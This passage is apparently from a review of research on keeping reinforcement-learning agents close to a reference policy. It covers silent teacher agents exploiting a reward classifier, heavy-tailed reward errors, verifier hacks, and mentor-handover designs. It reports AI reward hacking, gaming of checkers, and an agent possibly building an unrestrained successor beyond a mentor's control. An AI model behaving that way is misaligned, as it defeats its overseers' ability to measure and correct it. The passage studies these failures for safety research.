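The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Empty replies also use few tokens, so a teacher who says nothing and gets silence in return can collect many rewards in one conversation. Agents with a KL budget of 20 nats learned to do this. They used much of their budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability. They also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more turns. Agents with 10 nats used the same strategy but couldn't always sustain it.

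GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model the better teacher in 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 88.7% of those with the 20-nat agents. It rated the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3% of comparisons.

When Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total KL budget, the average divergence per token halved. The proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Developers who monitor only the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

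The agents were probably further from human teachers than from Mixtral. An agent 10 nats from its prior can always do something that the prior does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." The guess is reasonable, but they had no data on how often real teachers do this.

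The experiment leaves a central step of the theory untested. The proof relies on high-utility behaviour being simple because a short program can search for whatever maximises utility. Silence is simple for other reasons, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, no unprecedented event set off the change, and the resulting teacher was rude rather than dangerous. The reward scheme also encouraged the strategy, because it rewarded every reply and so favoured short ones. There were only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. The experiment does support the claim that an agent can incur a KL penalty once, when it switches to a simple pattern, and then almost none for continuing it.

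### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

For example, suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to action A and 0.1 to action B, while the other assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If some credible model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action.

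If the set contains the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Replacing the imitator with the person in the KL divergence can then only reduce it, so

KL(π||person) ≤ KL(π||imitator)

An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person, so it can't do anything the person would never do. But the guarantee for merely rare events is no better than before. If the person would cause a disaster once in a billion times, an agent within 10 nats could still cause it about half the time.

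This works only if the true model stays in the set. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models at least as credible. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. If the shortest program that models the person were 1,000 bits long, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% would require an α below about 10⁻³⁰³. The set would then include a vast number of models, and the imitator would ask for help whenever they disagreed.

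It would ask less often over time, since the sum over all steps of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. But nobody can compute the imitator, and there is no established way to approximate it. Replacing the full set with several neural networks might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. An agent might also find no action within its budget, and would then have to stop or ask.

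Even a perfect version would limit what an agent could achieve, and people want AI systems to do some things that no person could do. Cohen and colleagues concede this and expect their approach to allow somewhat superhuman performance, but not the best possible. A long sequence of steps that a person might take could still solve a problem that no person has solved, but the agent could not use a method that requires strange steps.

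### When the errors in the reward have heavy tails

Even if the prior copied the trusted policy perfectly, the reward could still be wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the true value of an action plus an error. Whether a KL penalty helps depends heavily on how often very large errors occur under the prior. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

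Suppose an action drawn from the prior has a measured reward above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A reward above 1,000 then has a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the prior. The agent can get the same increase with less divergence by favouring rarer actions. A reward above 1,000,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 but requires only 0.0003 nats. By favouring actions with even higher rewards, the agent can gain any amount of measured reward with arbitrarily little divergence.

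If these extreme rewards come from errors and the true value has a light tail, the true value hardly rises on average, because a small divergence can't raise the mean of a light-tailed quantity by much. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the mean by at most about 0.55, and 0.0003 nats by at most about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues call very high measured reward with no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

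The formula for the optimal policy fails in this case, because the prior's average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β. The agent can always find a policy with a higher score, so there is no optimum. A real reward model scores a finite number of texts, so the average can't be infinite, but a few extremely large errors could have much the same effect.

The results are much better when the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value then grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that true value has no upper limit. If both are normally distributed, with variances σ_V² for true value and σ_X² for the error, the optimal policy raises measured reward by (σ_V² + σ_X²)/β and true value by σ_V²/β. When the variances are equal, true value therefore rises by half as much as measured reward.

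Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. They used one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in reward. They couldn't search every possible text, so heavy tails may still exist further out.

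Even light-tailed reward errors can prevent improvement if they depend on a response's true quality. Suppose responses of middling quality get large random errors and all others get none. The highest measured rewards then all go to middling responses, so selecting for reward doesn't improve quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such a dependence explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling as the KL divergence grew.

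Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent extreme errors in it, but extreme rewards sometimes reflect real outcomes. A trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no reason to avoid a loss ten times larger than that limit. Harm can also have a heavy tail, and then a small divergence no longer guarantees that true value stays near its original level. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to 1% takes only 0.15 nats, however bad the disaster is.

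### Replies and tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly adds further information about what is safe or correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why closeness alone can't supply it. They consider a program that checks answers and accepts every correct one, but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If the correct answers and hacks swapped places, the program would return the same verdicts. A method that uses only those verdicts and the policy, such as a KL penalty, can't distinguish the two cases, so any change that reduces hacks in one reduces correct answers in the other.

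When two kinds of answer earn the same reward, the KL penalty keeps the odds between them the same as under the prior. Suppose the prior gives correct answers 10% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, and both earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives correct answers 91% of the time and hacks 9% of the time. The odds stay at ten to one, so hacks can't overtake correct answers, but they become nine times as common as under the prior. Training without the penalty can be worse. Moya and colleagues simulated a case in which hacks started as 30% of accepted answers. The acceptance rate rose throughout training, while correctness rose at first and then fell.

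Their remedy is to have someone check a sample of the accepted answers. Training then pushes the model away from the hacks this uncovers, in a direction chosen not to slow the rise in acceptance. In a test with a language model, correctness had been falling as the reward rose, and the correction reversed this decline. The method can't correct a type of hack that the checks never cover.

Other researchers question whether a good enough reference policy exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if the reference performs poorly, an agent kept close to it will also perform poorly, while a weaker penalty lets the agent exploit the reward again. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, describe the same conflict between preventing reward exploitation and allowing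 real improvement.

One proposed agent needs no safe reference policy. When it has a surprising experience, it simulates further training with and without that experience, then scores the two resulting policies by its current estimates of value. It learns from the experience only if the policy trained with it scores at least as high as the one trained without it. In one small grid-world test, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. An ordinary learner steps into the bucket, while the new agent keeps watering.

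Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. However, it has to start with experience in which the agent doesn't exploit a loophole in the reward. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this experience in versions with the loophole removed, so a designer would already have to know about the loophole. For the robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the loophole.

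According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and others showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and suggested comparing how often two policies visit each situation instead. This helps when a small change in actions has large consequences, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly further on a mountain road. But the result on heavy tails still applies if this comparison uses KL divergence.

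*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies where small changes in the model's parameters hardly affect the reward, instead of keeping the policy close to a reference. It argues that the reward is more accurate for such policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. The paper finds that training with this reward needs no KL penalty, whereas removing the penalty with an ordinary reward model led to much worse results.

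*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies pessimism to the agent's beliefs about the world. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L, where L is large. The agent has one or more trusted mentors, and a mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of future value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, this happens once the agent assigns a probability of at least 0.2% to receiving the lowest reward from then on.

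After a simple event with no precedent, an open-minded Bayesian agent can't rule out that everything has changed. That uncertainty lets an agent KL-regularised to a Bayesian imitator switch to pursuing reward with only a small KL penalty, but it makes an agent of this design expect the worst and hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each bit of the event's complexity, so for a 20-bit event it is about a million times a fixed constant.

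An earlier agent, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), also deferred to a mentor, but its pessimism came from considering the worst of a set of credible world models. The newer agent has a bound on how quickly it learns to match its best mentor, and it relies on mentors less and less often. The expected number of handovers for safety has a fixed limit, though this can be large. For L = 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a world whose program is 100 bits long, the limit is about seven million steps.

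Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent is impossible to compute exactly. It also avoids harmless new events as readily as harmful ones, so it can't reach any simple milestone that its mentors never reach. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.
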